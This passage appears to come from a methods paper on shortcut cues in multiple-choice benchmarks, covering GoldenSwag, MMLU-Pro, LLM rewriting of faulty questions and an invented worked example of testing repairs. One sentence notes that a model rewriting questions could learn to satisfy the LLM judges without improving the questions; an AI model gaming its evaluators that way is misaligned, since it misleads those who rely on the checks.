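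One filter for option length created a new cue. Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B scored 72% when the correct answer was the longest option and 59% when it was not. They deleted every question whose shortest option was more than 30% shorter than its longest. If the gap was between 15% and 30%, they deleted the question only when the longest option was correct. In the remaining questions with a 15% to 30% gap, the longest option is therefore always wrong, and a classifier could learn to rule it out.

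Balepur and colleagues audited both versions with BenchMarker, using language models as judges.

| Measure | HellaSwag | GoldenSwag |
|---|---|---|
| More than one correct answer | 18% | 4% |
| Options of different lengths | 52% | 43% |
| Grammatical clash between stem and options | 68% | 79% |
| Flagged as having a shortcut | 31% | 34% |
| Average accuracy of ten models | 78% | 84% |

The first two rows show improvements the filters were meant to produce. Deletion cannot create a grammatical clash in a question, so the rise in the third row must come from which questions remained. Claude had labelled the grammar of the stem and the options, but no filter specifically tested whether each option followed grammatically from the stem.

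The rise in the shortcut rate could be chance, since the margin of error for the difference between two samples of 1,000 questions would be about 4 points. The rate itself is also uncertain, because the main BenchMarker audit put it at 14% for HellaSwag. Only the comparison between the two versions is useful, and it shows no improvement.

The models that judged the first three rows also make mistakes. Across all the writing rules, they agreed with human annotators on roughly 80% of labels, while labeling every question sound would have matched the annotators on 74%. Even so, the fall from 18% to 4% is large enough to suggest that GoldenSwag has fewer ambiguous questions than HellaSwag. It does not fix the shortcut, however.

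### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro added distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten, whereas GoldenSwag removed questions. MMLU-Pro also dropped many easy questions from MMLU and brought in others. The table combines the BenchMarker audit with the classifier results of Chandak and colleagues.

| Measure | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the options, normalised score | 0.19 | 0.34 |
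| Flagged as having a shortcut | 12% | 12% |
| Implausible distractors | 7% | 17% |
| Distractors that are in fact correct | 10% | 22% |
| Average accuracy of ten models | 79% | 63% |

One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but a language model had added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing. Models split between the two, so accuracy fell for a reason unrelated to chemistry.

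Such questions could explain a noticeable part of the drop in scores. Suppose each faulty question has two correct options and models that know the answer choose evenly between them. An increase in the share of faulty questions from 10% to 22% would then lower scores by up to 6 percentage points, out of a total drop of 16.

Balepur and colleagues attribute the faults to the distractors that language models wrote. But the new distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones. If each distractor were equally likely to be faulty, independently of the rest, tripling their number would raise the share of questions with an implausible one from 7% to

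1 − (1 − 0.07)³ ≈ 20%,

and the share with a correct one from 10% to about 27%. The observed figures, 17% and 22%, are slightly lower. This assumes that one faulty distractor is enough for the judge to flag a question, and it ignores the change in the questions themselves. A designer who adds six distractors to every question should in any case expect more faulty questions, even from a careful writer.

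Real shortcuts could have increased even though the shortcut rate didn't change, because some of BenchMarker's flags come from lucky guesses, which are rarer with ten options than with four. The classifier's higher score is consistent with such an increase.

Most of the prompted models that Raman and colleagues tested exploited MMLU-Pro's options less than MMLU's, although two Mistral models did the opposite. But reasoning models still exploited MMLU-Pro's options more than non-reasoning models exploited MMLU's.

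A designer who tested MMLU-Pro only with non-reasoning models would have concluded that the extra options helped, but newer models more than cancelled that improvement. Raman and colleagues conclude that harder distractors alone are not a reliable remedy.

### Having models rewrite faulty questions

Balepur and colleagues also tried to repair questions one at a time. They gave TruthfulQA questions to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B, along with the writing errors BenchMarker had found in each question, and asked for corrected versions. They then ran BenchMarker again.

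| Model that rewrote the questions | At least two errors, before | At least two errors, after | No errors, after | At least one new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

The rewriting helped overall, but each model added a new error to more than half of the questions. Claude produced the most flawless questions but also the most questions with new errors, so counting only the successes would have been misleading.

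Some of the new errors may be mistakes by the judges. If a judge had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a sound question on each of the 19 rules, about 62% of sound questions (1 − 0.95¹⁹) would get at least one false flag. A designer can estimate how often this happens by having a model reword sound questions without changing their structure, then counting the new errors BenchMarker reports. The experiment also tried only one simple prompt. Repeated rounds of rewriting and checking might do better, although a model could then learn to satisfy the judges without improving the questions.

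These figures cover writing errors, which are different from shortcuts, so they do not show whether the rewritten options revealed less about the correct answer. Checking that would require training a new classifier on the rewritten questions.

### Removed, moved or hidden

If choices-only scores fall after a repair, the cue may be gone, another cue may have replaced it, or the same cue may remain in a form that only a stronger test can detect. To tell these apart, the designer can train one classifier on the original questions and another on the repaired ones, then test both on repaired questions that neither saw in training. Neither classifier should be one that was used to filter questions during the repair.

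| Outcome | Prompted model | Classifier trained before the repair | Classifier trained after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
| Moved to another cue | Often falls | Falls | Stays well above chance |
| Hidden from weak tests | Falls | Stays well above chance | Stays well above chance |

The earlier classifier can detect only the old cues. If it fails on the repaired benchmark while a new classifier succeeds, the new one must be using different cues. If both succeed, the old cues are still there and the prompted model has stopped using them.

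A low score on all three tests is the best available evidence that the repair worked. But on 1,000 four-option questions, a score of 25% has a 95% interval that reaches 27.7%, so the true normalised score could still be as high as about 0.04. The new classifier must also have fit its training questions and had enough of them. After a large deletion, it may do badly just because it has less to learn from. The random deletion controls for this if the designer also trains a classifier on that subset.

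Prompted scores fell on GoldenSwag but the trained classifier's did not, so GoldenSwag did not remove the shortcut. Most of its cues are probably hidden, because its distractors came unchanged from HellaSwag, but the length filter may have moved some. Testing a HellaSwag-trained classifier on GoldenSwag would help settle this. The new distractors in the surgical-video benchmark by Perez and colleagues had a similar effect, lowering scores a lot before fine-tuning but only a little after it.

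In MMLU-Pro, the shortcut seems more likely to have moved than disappeared, probably to the style of the added wrong options. Cues can also move after questions are deleted, so Iterative Bias Pruning retrains its scorer after each round.

### A worked report on an invented benchmark

In this invented example, a designer has 1,000 questions with four options each. The correct answer is in position C in 34% of them. It is the longest option in 40%, the second longest in 25%, the third longest in 20% and the shortest in 15%.

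The designer first prompts a strong model with the options alone. The designer then trains a choices-only classifier on four fifths of the questions and tests it on the remaining fifth, rotating the split until every question has been tested. After each repair, the designer repeats both tests, training a new classifier each time. The designer shuffles the options in every version except the original.

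| Version | Questions | Chance | Prompted model | New classifier | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 25.0% | 38.0% ± 3.0 | 52.0% ± 3.1 | 0.17 and 0.36 |
| Shuffled | 1,000 | 25.0% | 36.0% ± 3.0 | 46.0% ± 3.1 | 0.15 and 0.28 |
| One distractor deleted per question | 1,000 | 33.3% | 35.5% ± 3.0 | 52.0% ± 3.1 | 0.03 and 0.28 |
| 400 questions deleted by a filter | 600 | 25.0% | 27.0% ± 3.6 | 39.0% ± 3.9 | 0.03 and 0.19 |
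| 400 questions deleted at random | 600 | 25.0% | 36.0% ± 3.8 | 45.0% ± 4.0 | 0.15 and 0.27 |

The ± figures give 95% intervals in percentage points. They account only for uncertainty from sampling the questions, so the designer also retrains each classifier with different random splits to check that its score is stable.

Shuffling removed the order cue but left the text cues unchanged. Always answering C scored 34.0% before shuffling and 25.2% after. The classifier lost 180 questions it had previously gotten right and gained 120. McNemar's test gives 60²/300 = 12, above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the classifier had been using the order. The prompted model lost 130 questions and gained 110, a two-point drop that is not significant. The remaining normalised score of 0.28 must come from the text.

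The designer deleted one distractor at random from each question, which hid the shortcut but did not remove it. A classifier trained after the deletion still has a normalised score of 0.28. The old cues also still work, since a classifier trained before the deletion scores 51.0% ± 3.1 on the three remaining options, and picking the longest option now scores 48%, up from 40%. The prompted model had mostly been picking the odd one out, which is harder to spot among three options, so its interval now includes chance.

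**Deleting questions reduced the shortcut and partly moved it.** The filter, a classifier of a different type, had answered 460 of the shuffled questions correctly from the options, and the designer deleted 400 of these. The filter now scores 60 out of 600, or 10%, but only because the designer deleted questions it had answered correctly. The classifier trained before the deletion, which had no part in the filtering, falls from 46.0% to 28.0% ± 3.6. A newly trained one scores 39.0%, so it must have learned patterns that the earlier one did not use.

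After the repair, the correct answer is the longest option in 110 of the 600 questions (18%) and the second longest in 180 (30%), so a model can do better than chance by choosing the second longest.

The designer repeated the random deletion 100 times, and a new classifier scored between 41% and 49% in 95 of those runs. The 39.0% is below that range, so the improvement is unlikely to come from having fewer questions to train on.

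The repair also raised the share of questions with more than one correct answer from 4.0% to 6.3%. Human reviewers had found 40 such questions in the original benchmark, and 38 of them remained. With the stems restored, two neighbouring models out of ten swapped places in the ranking. At least one such swap occurred in 61 of the 100 random deletions, so the swap is not evidence that shortcuts had distorted the original ranking.

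None of the three versions passes. The designer releases the shuffled benchmark with all its options and questions, publishes the classifier's score of 0.28 alongside it, and has people write new distractors for the 400 questions that the filter selected.
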